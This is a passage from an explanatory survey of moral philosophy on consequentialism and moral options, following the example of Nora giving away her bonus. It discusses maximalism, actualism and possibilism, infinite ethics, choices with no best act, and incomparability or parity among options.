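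It's hard to know how lenient the best rules would be. A strict rule that people obeyed 30% of the time might do more good than a mild one they obeyed 80% of the time, and the answer could change if 70% of people internalized the rules instead of 90%. A more serious problem is that the best rules for a world in which nearly everyone accepts them may be bad rules for this one. If 90% of people gave modestly, charities might have all the money they could use, so the best rule might require no more of Nora than B. But if hardly anyone else gives, following that rule means leaving people without help she could easily provide. Rule consequentialists have to explain why a rule's effects in an imaginary society should determine what she may do in the real one.

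### Sacrifices that add up

Neither proposal deals fully with the series of gifts that made Singer's argument so demanding. Suppose there is a long line of ponds with a child drowning in each. Each rescue only muddies your clothes and takes a few minutes, but if you save every child you will never do anything else. Similarly, if Nora receives ten bonuses and does D each time, she loses 180 units and other people gain 1,000. Requiring a sacrifice only when others gain, say, at least five times what she loses wouldn't help. The ratio is the same for the ten gifts together as for each gift alone, so she would still have to make them all.

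Critics might therefore say that consequentialism is too demanding over a whole life, even if each demand is reasonable. Sobel replies that if everyone complied with consequentialism, the average person's life would go at least as well as under any other theory. He thinks the critics must be counting what people give up by complying and ignoring what they gain when others comply, which he compares to rejecting a tax code because taxes are high without considering what they pay for. This won't console Nora, who is richer than average and lives in a world where few people comply, but Sobel would say that the people she could help are in a worse position than she is. He also imagines someone who objects only that morality never lets up, and who would be content with an occasional "Morality Reduced Weekend", though people who don't get help are badly off on weekends too.

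Kant's account of beneficence is more flexible over time. He held that we must make other people's good one of our ends, but that we have some latitude about when and how much we help. Nora could keep one bonus and give away most of the next. But if the latitude is wide enough, it also lets her decline to help when helping would require no sacrifice. If it's narrow, the duty may still require large sacrifices when no smaller one would do a reasonable amount of good.

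A simpler idea is to cap the total sacrifice that morality can require in a lifetime. Hurka objects that someone who had reached the cap wouldn't have to spend even $1 to save a drowning child. He thinks it more plausible that the more someone has already given up, the larger the benefit to others must be before she has to give again. For the same reason, someone who has wrongly neglected others for years might have to help where another person would not. Hurka suggests that people who want to "give back" when they retire may be responding to something like this. But he doesn't think that even a lifetime of selfishness could oblige anyone to die to save two strangers.

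## What counts as one of the agent's alternatives

Under a cap on lifetime sacrifice, Nora's ten bonuses are parts of one long choice, whereas in the giving example a bonus is a choice of its own. The maximizing rule only compares an act with its alternatives, so we can't apply it until we have settled what the alternatives are. If D were not among Nora's options, C would be required, and if she could also give to a third charity that did more good with the same money, D would be wrong.

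A longer list of alternatives can also seem to make more acts permissible. When Nora does D, she gives something, she gives more than she would in C, and she gives to the better charity. Each of these seems to be something she may do, so it isn't obvious whether she has four permissible acts, counting D, or one.

### Which acts compete

In a 1966 book on the alternatives and consequences of actions, the philosopher Lars Bergström called a list of acts an alternative-set if the agent has to do one of them and cannot do two together. Maya's three acts meet both conditions, and so do the five acts in the giving example. Gustafsson (2024) gives the reasons for these conditions in *Binary act consequentialism*. If Nora could avoid every act on the list, the rule would ignore the outcome of doing none of them. If she could do two of them together, she wouldn't have to choose between them. "Giving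 something" can't be added to the list, because Nora does it whenever she does B, C, D or E.

Without these conditions, utilitarianism is open to an objection that Hector-Neri Castañeda made in a two-page article in 1968. He argued that it contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates his argument with a teacher on a warm day who would do best to open the window for air and shut the door against the noise. The utilitarian rule requires him to do both. Castañeda assumed that anyone required to do two things together is required to do each, so the teacher must open the window and must shut the door. But the rule requires an act only if it is better than every alternative, so opening the window would have to be better than shutting the door and also worse.

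Bergström replied that the teacher can both open the window and shut the door, so neither act is an alternative to the other. Leaving the window closed is an alternative to opening it, and leaving the door open is an alternative to shutting it.

That removes Castañeda's contradiction but not the difficulty behind it. Suppose the teacher would forget the door if he opened the window, and a noisy room is worse for the class than a stuffy one. Opening the window is then worse than leaving it closed, even though it is part of the best thing he can do. Harold Zellner made the same point in 1972 about a lecturer who ought to drive to campus and teach. But if he drove there, he would skip the class, and it would have been better to lend his car to a couple for a date.

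### Giving well and giving badly

Philosophers call this the problem of act versions. One act is a version of another if doing the first is a way of doing the second, and the two can have different consequences.

The giving example already contains a case. C and E are both ways of giving much, since they cost Nora the same. Suppose that an unexpected bill has put D out of reach, and that the worse charity's leaflet is lying on her kitchen table, so that if she gave much she would do E. How good is it for her to give much? What would actually happen is worth 30, and giving a little is worth 38. Now compare two lists:

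| List of alternatives | Values | Required act |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything; give a little; give much | 0; 38; 30 | Give a little |
| Keep everything; give a little; give much to the better charity; give much to the worse charity | 0; 38; 70; 30 | Give much to the better charity |

Both lists satisfy Bergström's conditions. The rule permits one act on each, but giving a little is required on the short list and wrong on the long one.

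Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, turns the problem into a proof that three plausible claims contradict one another:

1. Where an act with the best consequences is also best in every other moral respect, an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has better consequences.
2. If an act is permissible, so is anything the agent cannot avoid doing in the course of it.
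3. An act can have the best consequences even though something the agent cannot avoid doing in the course of it does not.

The first claim implies that Nora may give a lot to the better charity. The second then implies that she may give a lot. But giving a lot would turn out worse than giving a little, so the first claim also implies that giving a lot is impermissible.

Portmore keeps the second claim because people rely on it constantly. For example, someone who may kiss her partner passionately may kiss her partner. He thinks the third is undeniable, and supports it with the case of a doctor whose patient needs an injection. A proper dose would be best, no injection would be worse, and an improper dose would kill him. The doctor hates the patient and is now forming the intention to kill him, so if she injected him at all, he would die. Yet she ought to give him the proper dose. That leaves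 the first claim as the one to reject. The problem isn't limited to consequentialism, because the first claim covers only cases in which nothing counts against the best outcome, and most moral theories would accept it in those cases. Requiring good enough consequences instead of the best doesn't help either.

### The reviewer who would not write

The best-known version of the problem involves acts at different times. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 article, a journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He has time to write the review, and nobody else would do it as well. It would be best if he accepted and wrote it. If he declined, someone less suitable would write it. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, though nothing would prevent him from writing it, and nobody would review the book.

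Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take. Actualists judge each option by what would in fact happen if he took it, so they say he ought to decline.

Possibilism seems reckless when the stakes are higher. It would require Procrastinate to agree to write the review even if everyone knew he never would, no matter how terrible the result. A sensible friend would advise him to decline. Possibilists answer that good advice can be false about what someone ought to do. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. Hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, so he ought to turn right, but nobody should tell him to. Possibilists can add that Procrastinate has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write the review.

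Actualism has the opposite fault, since it lets people escape duties by being disposed to neglect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody. Actualists have to say that he should kill one person today, which is hard to accept as his duty, even if it is the least bad thing to hope for.

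Jackson and Pargetter were actualists who thought that what someone ought to do depends on which options are in question. If the options are accepting and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If they are the things he could do over the whole period, he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but he can avoid breaking any duty by accepting and writing, because then accepting wouldn't lead to disaster and he would have had no duty to decline. Jackson and Pargetter have to give up Castañeda's assumption, since on their view Procrastinate ought to accept and write but it isn't true that he ought to accept. Gustafsson objects that their view also contradicts itself, because declining is wrong on the detailed list of options and not wrong on the simple one.

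Portmore says the answer depends on whether Procrastinate could resolve now to start as soon as the book arrives, and whether the resolution would work. If so, writing is one of his options, and he ought to accept and make the resolution. If nothing he could think or resolve now would make any difference, he has no more control over writing the review than Portmore has over whether Congress will ban private firearms. Writing is then not among his present options, and he ought to decline. This seems right as advice, but it excuses the incorrigible procrastinator from a duty that a slightly better one has. Possibilists reject Portmore's account of options partly for this reason. They think writing is an option as long as Procrastinate could form the right intentions when the time came.

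Possibilists and actualists usually disagree about which act is permissible, but they can also disagree about how many are. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Andy can bring about the best outcome by giving his spare money to charity tomorrow, whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer. He finds philosophy tedious, but unless he reads it he will spend the money on more games. Possibilists permit him to do either tonight, because each is part of a course of action with the best outcome. Actualists require him to read Singer.

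### Passing permission down

Portmore's solution to the problem of act versions is maximalism, which he developed further in a 2019 book. Krister Bykvist, Campbell Brown and others have also discussed the view. Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2018) defines a maximal act as one that no other act implies. Baking a pie isn't maximal, because baking a pumpkin pie implies it. Baking a pumpkin pie isn't maximal either, because baking one and then taking it to a family Thanksgiving dinner implies it. Adding details in this way eventually gives a course of action with nothing of moral importance left to specify.

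Maximalism then has a rule in two parts:

1. A maximal act is permissible if and only if it has whatever feature makes acts right. For a maximizing consequentialist, this means that no other maximal act has better consequences.
2. Any other act is permissible if and only if the agent can do it as part of a permissible act.

Nora may therefore give much, because giving much to the better charity is a way of doing so, even though she would choose the worse one. She may not give much to the worse charity or give a little. The short list in the table above no longer applies, because "give much" isn't specific enough to be compared with anything.

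The rule also explains cases that a direct test of each act can't. Portmore imagines a doctor with two drugs, one for each hand. Together they will cure her patient, but either alone will kill him, and without them he will be in pain for life. The doctor has a grudge and is going to inject just one. She is permitted to give the first drug, even though he would die if she did, because she is permitted to give both, and giving both includes giving the first. The same explanation applies to the teacher's window and door.

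Permission doesn't pass in the other direction, from a general act to every version of it. Portmore points out that a father may feed his daughter but may not feed her shards of glass.

### Ross's paradox and other objections

In 1941 the legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out an odd result of inferences of this kind. If you ought to post a letter, it seems to follow that you ought to post it or burn it, since you can't post it without doing one or the other. Similarly, Nora can't do D without doing D or keeping everything. So in the original giving example, maximalism implies that she may, and even must, "give nearly all or keep everything", which sounds as if she may keep everything.

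Portmore thinks others have shown there is no real paradox here, and the maximalist has a good reply. If Nora keeps everything, she does one of the two things mentioned, but she also fails to do D, and that is wrong. The sentence misleads because people usually offer two options when either will do. Still, the reply shows that calling a general act permissible means little on this view. If Nora asks a friend whether she may give much when a bill has put D out of reach, the true answer is "yes", and she might then go home and do E. She would have learned more if the friend had told her in full what to do.

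Another objection is that maximalism gives the wrong explanation of why an act is permissible. Brushing your teeth seems permissible because it prevents decay, whatever else you do that evening. Portmore replies that it wouldn't be permissible if you only had a wire brush, or if a demon were going to kill your family unless you drank orange juice straight afterwards, which would damage your teeth more than not brushing. He thinks brushing is permissible only if there is some permissible way of brushing and carrying on with the evening. The examples are far-fetched, but they show that the permissibility of brushing depends on more than the brushing itself.

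Gustafsson has a more technical objection about what maximal acts are made of. In Portmore's version of his case, you may play a game with two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and might contain anything, including a large debt. After you agree to play, you learn that the opaque box holds $1 if you already intended to take both boxes when you agreed, and $1,000,001 if you didn't. Either way, you now take both boxes. You have performed the same voluntary acts in both cases, but you end up with $1,001 in one and $1,001,001 in the other. A theory whose maximal acts include only voluntary acts can't require you to avoid the reckless intention that cost you a million dollars.

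Gustafsson's own proposal, in *Combinative Consequentialism and the Problem of Act Versions* (2014), applies the maximizing test to complete combinations of acts. A combination settles everything the agent does and, by omission, everything she doesn't do. Agreeing with the early intention and agreeing without it can therefore belong to different combinations, provided that forming an intention counts as something one does. A smaller act is permissible in a derivative sense if the agent can do it as part of a permissible combination. Portmore replies by keeping maximalism and letting maximal options include intentions and other attitudes that respond to reasons. The two views then look very similar, and they agree about Nora.

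### Comparing an act only with not doing it

In his later paper, Gustafsson defends binary act consequentialism, a view he traces to Bentham. On this view, an act is right if and only if its outcome is no worse than the outcome of not doing it, so there is no list of specific alternatives. He uses reading his own paper as an example. It is unlikely to be the best paper a reader could choose, but if she put it down she would probably pick up something similar, so continuing is probably no worse than stopping.

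Gustafsson argues from the logic of "ought". If someone ought to do an act, then not doing it is wrong. "Not giving nearly all" isn't a maximal act, because there are many ways of doing it, so a maximalist can explain why it is wrong only by using the second part of the rule. Gustafsson finds it odd that acts wrong in the same sense should be wrong for such different reasons. He grants that his combinative view may escape this objection, but says that it departs from act consequentialism.

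But the binary view seems to permit far more than maximalism does. Suppose Nora can do any of the five acts and is going to keep everything. If she didn't do C, she would do A, so C is better than not doing it. The same is true of B, D and E. On this view, then, she ought to do each of them, even the wasteful gift in E, although she can do only one. Jacob Ross has a more troubling example, in which a grandfather is about to give a child arsenic by mistake. Giving her water would be better, but so would giving her drain cleaner, so on the binary view it is also true that he ought to give her drain cleaner.

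Gustafsson answers that a conscientious agent looks at all the verdicts together. If Nora did C, she would be failing to do D, and C is worse than D, so not doing D would be wrong. The same goes for B and E. She does nothing wrong only if she does D, which is also the only act the other views permit. Gustafsson says that, in general, a person does something wrong on the binary view if and only if she does something wrong on the combinative view.

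None of this guarantees that the agent can avoid doing wrong. Gustafsson (2019) argues in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* that, on standard assumptions about free will and about what people would do if they acted differently, there are choices with finitely many alternatives in which the agent would violate the theory whichever one they took.

### Seven permissible acts and one permissible evening

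Setting such cases aside, suppose Nora could do three things this evening. She could transfer the money for D, which is worth 82, tell her brother about the charity, which is worth 5, and water a neighbour's plants, which is worth 1. She can do or omit each independently, so there are eight possible evenings. The maximizing rule permits only the one in which she does all three, which is worth 88. An evening in which she forgets only the plants is worth 87 and is wrong.

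By the second part of the maximalist rule, she may also do anything that the best evening includes. That covers each of the three acts, each pair, and all three together, which makes seven permissible acts. Ten independent acts would make 1,023. But she has to do all seven to avoid doing wrong, and only one possible evening includes them all. They are seven descriptions of all or part of that evening. The same is true of the four acts that seemed permissible at the start of this section.

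An agent has a moral option only if there are permissible acts that she can't do together. If x and y are both permissible on the maximalist view and Nora can't do both, then one permissible course of action includes x and a different one includes y. For a maximizer who can rank all the courses, two courses can both be permissible only if they tie for best, as Andy's evenings do for a possibilist. Describing the courses in more detail can reveal such ties, for example if Nora could make the transfer equally well on her phone or her laptop, but it can't make courses of unequal value both permissible.

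Dividing the alternatives more coarsely does no better. If Nora's ten bonuses were one long choice, the maximizing rule would let her keep one and give generously from the rest only if keeping one were part of a best ten-year course, perhaps because without a year off she would stop donating altogether. But if that course were better than every other, the rule would require her to take the year off.

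## Ties, infinite totals and choices with no best act

Suppose Nora finds a second good charity. Her sixth option, F, is to give it nearly all of her bonus, with the same benefit and cost as D. Neither D nor F has a better alternative, so the maximizing rule permits either, while A, B, C and E remain wrong.

This is a real moral option, but it frees her from very little. Zimmerman (1993), in *Supererogation and Doing the Best One Can*, describes a choice among four acts worth 10, 10, 5 and 0. The agent may do either of the first two, but she is obligated to do one of them. She would have no obligation only if all four were worth 10. Nora likewise has to give up 18 units, whichever charity she picks.

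A tie could also give someone a choice between helping others and pleasing himself. Zimmerman imagines a charitable act that comes out exactly equal to buying an expensive compact disc player, on a theory that gives the agent's own interests extra weight. If the buyer would enjoy the player slightly more, or the charitable act would do slightly more good, the better act would be required and the other would be wrong. People who think Nora may choose between C and D don't usually think her freedom depends on the two values being exactly equal.

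### How common ties are

If we count every effect of an act, as Moore did, and measure good on a finely graded scale, exact ties are probably rare. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* gives the example of choosing between two flavours of ice cream that you like equally, when the choice affects nobody else. But nearly all choices affect other people. The assistant may take a second longer to reach one of the tubs, so the next customer leaves the café a second later. Small changes in timing can alter which child a couple conceives, and after a few generations the two choices will have led to different populations. The flavours tie only if those populations enjoy exactly the same amount of good, which is extremely unlikely.

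Ties are much more common if we rank acts by their expected consequences. You have no reason to think that choosing vanilla over chocolate will have better remote effects, so those effects cancel out in your estimate. Ties are less common between charities than between ice cream flavours, because Nora will usually have some evidence that one charity does a little more good than another.

Some acts would tie even if we knew all their effects. Two acts tie if their outcomes are the same in every respect that matters, as they might be when the last person alive decides which hand to use to lift a cup. A coarse scale of value would produce other ties. Suppose value came only in steps of 25, so that we had to round each net value in the giving example to the nearest step. C and D would both be worth 75, and Nora could do either. But other people would still gain more from D than Nora would lose,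 and it is hard to see why a consequentialist should ignore the difference. Nora would also lose this freedom if D's net value were 88, since it would round to 100 and make C wrong again.

A ceiling on value could have the same effect. If no outcome could be worth more than 70, C and D would tie at 70. But if value rose towards a limit without reaching it, D would always be worth slightly more than C.

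### Infinite totals

Bostrom's "Infinite Ethics" (2011) raises the possibility that nothing we do can make the world better. Many cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is infinite. If it is, and has planets like ours throughout, it probably contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Nora can affect only finitely many of them. Her gift would add 82 units to an infinite amount of good, and infinity plus 82 is no larger than infinity. Keeping the money or robbing the charity would lead to the same total.

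Whether the acts tie depends on how much bad there is. If the amount were finite, every act would lead to the same infinite total. If it is infinite too, the total is infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value, so the acts can't be compared. Either way, no act has a better alternative, so the maximizing rule permits them all. Doubting the cosmology doesn't avoid the problem for anyone who ranks acts by expected value, because even a small chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite or undefined.

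People who want Nora to have more options do not want her to have this many. Philosophers who make proposals about infinite value treat the result as a defect to repair, and *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* counts both "universal silence" and "universal permissiveness" as unattractive results for a moral theory.

The simplest repair is to compare only the differences that acts make. We match up the people or places in two outcomes, subtract each one's value in one outcome from its value in the other, and add up the differences. Distant galaxies then cancel out, D is 82 units better than A, and Nora's whole table is restored, along with the verdict that only D is permissible.

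This method can't be fully impartial. Suppose an endless line of people is numbered in both directions from 0. In one outcome, everyone from 1 upwards is happy and the rest feel nothing. In another, person 0 is happy as well. The method ranks the second outcome higher because it adds one person's happiness, and this seems right, since nobody loses. But we could also get the second outcome from the first by passing each person's condition to the neighbour numbered one lower. If it never matters who is happy, so long as the pattern of happiness is the same, the two outcomes must be equally good. Anyone who accepts that principle must therefore reject the principle that helping someone without making anyone else worse off makes things better. The conflict only appears when infinitely many people change places, so Nora can still give equal weight to everyone she might help.

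Adding up differences also fails when there are infinitely many of them, because the sum may depend on the order in which we add. "Expansionism", which Vallentyne and Kagan developed in a 1997 paper, handles some of these cases by comparing totals within a region as the region grows. Suppose there is an endless row of planets. In one outcome, two happy planets are followed by an unhappy one, and the pattern repeats. In the other, happy and unhappy planets alternate. Both outcomes contain infinite good and infinite bad. But if each happy planet adds one unit and each unhappy planet subtracts one, the first outcome is ahead from the fourth planet onwards and its lead grows without limit, so expansionists can call it better.

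Their method makes the value of an outcome depend on where people are. Each row contains infinitely many planets of both kinds, so we could turn the second pattern into the first just by moving planets. The outcome would improve without anyone becoming happier, which is an odd result for a theory that values only happiness.

Other proposals have problems too. Hyperreal numbers include infinite numbers that get larger when we add 82, so using them would let D beat A again, but we would have to choose arbitrarily which infinite number an endless sum equals. Giving less weight to later people can keep the total finite, but at a discount rate of 1% a year, someone living a thousand years from now would count less than one twenty-thousandth as much as someone living today. The survey post *On infinite ethics* concludes that such proposals tend to leave many choices unranked, conflict with plausible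 principles, or both.

For ordinary decisions these failures may not matter. Wilkinson (2021) argues that modified theories can give plausible comparisons in the cases we care about most. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that many of these theories let us reason as if only the finite part of the universe we can affect existed. They also describe improbable but possible physical scenarios in which our acts would have infinite predictable effects, and consider the resulting problems unsolved. If a modified theory works for Nora, she again has only one permissible act, and if none does, she may do anything. Neither result matches the ordinary belief that she may choose among several decent acts but not the rest.

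### Choices with no best act

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes John Pollock's example of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and his question of when we should drink it. Suppose the owner will never die, drinking the wine after n days is worth n units, and never drinking it is worth nothing. Whatever day she chooses, the next day would be better, and any day is better than never. Every option has a better alternative, so the maximizing rule permits none of them.

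The wine case concerns only its owner's pleasure, but there are moral versions. Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, cites a case from Christoph Fehige in which John can relieve any number of people from starvation by saying the number. He also describes Blake Barley's "Deontic Dial", which someone can set to any number from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 causes disaster, but between them a higher setting is always better. So the problem can arise without unlimited amounts of good. Even if the results could never be worth more than 100 units, 0.99 would be worse than 0.999, and there would be no best setting.

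Muñoz uses the dial against the idea that people are obligated to do whatever is best. The dial has no best setting, so that idea implies no obligations and can't even rule out the two disastrous settings. The maximizing rule for permissibility does rule them out, along with every other setting.

If the ranking is complete, a choice among finitely many acts always has one act, or several tied acts, ranked highest. Every choice people actually face may be of this kind. Nora's bonus comes in whole cents, and John has only so much time to say a number. But the maximizing rule is supposed to explain what makes acts permissible, and its defenders would need a reason to think the explanation applies only when there are finitely many options.

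A cleverly worded request solves the problem only if there is a greatest amount to ask for. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, mentions in passing that someone with a free wish might ask for her own greatest future well-being "in those very terms". Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, imagines a genie who will grant any degree of well-being, with no highest degree. He cannot grant a request for the greatest well-being, just as no one can name the largest whole number.

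The problem can also arise from a series of simple choices, which Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, distinguish from a single choice with infinitely many options. Each evening the owner of the wine can open it or wait. If she would open it tomorrow, waiting tonight is better, so she waits. If she reasons this way every evening, she never drinks the wine, which is the worst outcome.

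### A dilemma or an exception

When no option is best, a maximizer can accept that every option is wrong. Tucker reports that Roy Sorensen takes a parallel view of rationality, on which a person with no best option must choose irrationally. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, argues that some of these choices are "moral knots", in which the agent can't avoid violating at least one obligation. He reserves the word "dilemma" for the narrower case in which someone is obligated to do each of two things but can't do both.

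John's case shows why the distinction is useful. If the maximizing rule is true, he is obligated not to say 1, not to say 2, and so on for every number. He can meet any finite set of these obligations by saying a higher number. He can meet all of them only by saying nothing, which is also wrong because everyone then starves.

The obvious objection is that John does wrong whether he feeds one person or a billion. Maximizers can answer that feeding one person is a much worse wrong. They can compare the two acts with each other, but they can't measure how wrong each is by its distance from the best act, as we did in Nora's table, because there is no best act and no limit to the totals he could reach. The comparison also doesn't tell John when to stop, since he could always do something less wrong.

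When every act has a better alternative, most philosophers Tucker cites, including Pollock and Slote, think the agent may choose some arbitrarily high option. A maximizer can adopt this as an exception to the rule, so that in these cases an act is permissible if its consequences reach a certain level. When at least one act has no better alternative, only acts with no better alternative are still permissible.

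Tucker argues that accepting such an exception isn't satisficing in his sense. A satisficer aims at a good enough result for its own sake, whereas the person facing the genie may want as much as she can get and settles for less only because there is no maximum. In the giving example, Nora has a best act, so the exception doesn't apply and C and E are still wrong.

It's much harder to say where the level should be. Suppose John may stop at feeding a million people. He could have fed two million with no more effort, which looks like the same waste that made E seem indefensible. A defender can reply that someone who does E has an alternative that isn't open to the same objection, while John doesn't, because he could always have said a higher number. That is a good reason not to require the best of him, but it doesn't support setting the level at a million rather than a billion.

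The exception also has a stranger consequence. Suppose John can feed at most a billion people. A billion is then the best number, and he acts wrongly if he says "one million". Without the cap, there is no best number, so the exception applies and saying "one million" becomes permissible, although John has only gained better options. This can't happen under the ordinary maximizing rule, because an act that has no better alternative among many options has none among fewer of them. A permissible act therefore stays permissible when other options are removed. Economists call this principle contraction consistency, and a maximizer who makes the exception has to give it up.

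## Acts that cannot be ranked against each other

An exact tie gives Nora a moral option, but a slight improvement to either act removes it. If the second charity became slightly more efficient, F would be better than D and she would have to choose F. Some other pairs of acts may be neither equally good nor ranked one above the other. Slightly improving one act in such a pair need not make it better than the other. Gaps like this in the ranking can make more acts permissible without changing the maximizing rule.

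### Optimal and maximal acts

To allow gaps in the ranking, we can drop the numbers that V gave to acts and say only that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative is better. The exact wording then matters. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) calls an act optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better.

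Every optimal act is maximal, because if an act is at least as good as every alternative, no alternative is better than it. When the ranking is complete, every maximal act is also optimal. When some acts cannot be ranked against each other, an act can be maximal without being optimal.

In an old story, a donkey starves because it can't decide between two heaps of hay. Suppose one heap is larger and the other fresher, and neither is better, but they aren't equally good. Then neither heap is at least as good as the other, so eating from either one isn't optimal, and neither is starving. A rule that permitted only optimal acts would make all three options wrong and give the donkey no reason to eat. A rule that permits maximal acts forbids only starving. The maximizing rule therefore has to permit maximal acts, as its "no alternative is better" wording already does. Sen points out that people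 may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging their options, which he calls "decisional inescapability".

If there are finitely many acts and the betterness relation has no cycles, at least one act is maximal, so the rule can't make every act wrong the way it did with the wine that improves forever.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for such gaps is what Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose you are choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, and know a great deal about both.

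1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The same accounting career with an extra $500 a year would be better than the original accounting career.
3. The improved accounting career would not be better than skydiving.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one of them would be better than the other.
5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

The argument also applies to public choices. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome 1997) describes a government deciding whether to preserve a stretch of rainforest or open it to commercial exploitation. If neither policy is better, another thousand dollars of profit would presumably not make exploitation better.

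Someone could reject the first step by saying that one career is better but you don't know which. The extra $500 would then leave you as unsure as before, because you were unsure about the facts. This is sometimes right, but it is less convincing if you have tried both careers and still can't tell which is better. The more interesting disagreement is about what the first and third steps mean.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

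Joseph Raz accepts the steps. He says it is false that either option is better and false that they are equally good, and he treats this as a sign that they are incomparable, meaning that there is no further truth about how their values compare.

Chang agrees that all three claims are false but thinks that the careers can still be compared. Her "chaining argument" starts with a miserable accounting job on a tiny salary, which is plainly worse than the skydiving career. The salary and the job then improve by tiny steps until the job becomes the original accounting career. One tiny step could hardly turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, so the original careers are comparable too. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth, which she calls being "on a par".

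This looks like the argument that nobody is bald because losing one hair can't make someone bald. Chang replies to this kind of objection that the hardest comparisons are not borderline cases of a vague word. Broome thinks they are. He compares an adventurous career with a secure one at every possible salary. The secure career is better at a very high salary and worse at a very low one, but in between is a range of salaries where there seems to be no answer. On Raz's or Chang's account, it is false throughout this range that either career is better, while on Broome's it is neither true nor false.

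His argument depends on the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He supports it with the example of Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. Suppose the candidates are Wye and Exe. If the claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, and the same claim about Exe isn't, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe.

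Suppose that throughout a zone of middling salaries, it is definitely false that either career is better. The upper edge of the zone is presumably blurred. At salaries near that edge, it is false that the adventurous career is better and unsettled whether the secure one is. The collapsing principle then implies that the secure career is better at those salaries, so the edge cannot be blurred. It would have to fall at some exact salary, which nobody could detect. Broome finds this harder to believe than the claim that the whole zone is vague.

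Luke Elson has since offered a counterexample to the collapsing principle. He prefers large countries for his holidays and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination for him than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large. In his later chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts that this refutes the principle as a universal truth. He thinks Elson's preference is too contrived to show much about ordinary comparisons, but he bases his case on other grounds.

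If two acts are incomparable or on a par, then definitely neither is better, so the rule definitely permits both. If it is vague which is better, the rule doesn't definitely permit both. Broome uses a standard theory of vagueness on which a vague statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. He thinks each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, so on each of them one of the two acts is wrong unless they tie, though which one is wrong varies. He concludes that in the middle of the zone both acts are only borderline permissible. On this view, an unsettled ranking makes it unclear which act is permissible, rather than making more acts permissible.

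### A margin of 15

Suppose there are gaps in the ranking of Nora's acts, so that one act is better than another only if its net value is higher by more than 15. D is worth 82 and C is worth 70, so neither is better than the other. D's net value is higher than B's by 44, E's by 52 and A's by 82, so D is better than all three. The maximizing rule therefore permits only C and D.

Unlike a tie, this option survives small changes. D could improve by up to 3 units without making C wrong. But the option depends on which other acts are available. If Nora could also sell her car and donate the proceeds, benefiting others by 120 at a cost to her of 30, that act would be worth 90. It would be better than C but not better than D, so C would be wrong and D would still be permissible. With a complete ranking, a new act can make two equally good acts both wrong, but never just one of them. Economists call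 this property expansion consistency. A maximizer who allows gaps has to give it up, though contraction consistency still holds.

However, a flat margin also permits waste. If Nora could do D but lose 5 units to a needless bank fee, the result would be within 15 units of D and so permissible. The margin also leaves B and E unranked, although they help others equally and B leaves Nora 8 units better off. This contradicts the small-improvement argument itself, which treats the accounting career with $500 more as simply better. We should add that an act is better than another, whatever the margin, if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Requiring only that it be not worse for anyone else would be too weak, because Brian Hedden shows that this version of the principle makes betterness cyclical when some goods are on a par.

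With this addition, the margin applies only where something is gained and something else is lost. D is better for the people the charity helps, and C is better for Nora. These two gains might be too different in kind to weigh exactly, or it might be indeterminate how much Nora's interests should count. The number 15 is only a model of this inexactness or indeterminacy. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that parity in particular can't be represented by giving each option a range of values, which is in effect what a margin does.

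Most people would also let Nora do B. A margin of 45 would permit exactly B, C and D, which is probably close to ordinary opinion. But it would mean that we can't rank an act that does 100 units of good for others and leaves Nora 18 units worse off against one that does 40 and leaves her 2 worse off. That is hard to believe. People think B is permissible because they think Nora doesn't have to do D, even though it's better, not because they think the two can't be ranked. Gaps in the ranking might explain why she may choose between causes as different as a hospice and a school, but they don't explain well why she may keep some of her money.

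### Passing up a dollar

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raises a difficulty about such gaps when the agent is uncertain about outcomes. Suppose you can't rank two prizes, say a painting and a motorcycle. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the left box. You can't see inside either box. May you take the one on the right?

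The left box does not seem better than the right. Each box has an even chance of holding either prize, and the left box also holds a dollar. Whichever way the coin landed, you are choosing between one prize with a dollar and the other prize without it. If the prizes cannot be ranked, adding a dollar to one doesn't make it better than the other. So you already know that if you looked inside, you would find the right box no worse than the left.

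Hare thinks you should take the dollar, and *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports him. On that view, we should compare the boxes by how likely each is to give us an outcome at least as good as any given one, even when we can't rank all the outcomes. By that test, the left box is better. But *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops the result that no theory of choice can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that are each plausible on their own. Anyone who takes a side on whether you must take the dollar therefore has to give up some plausible principle.

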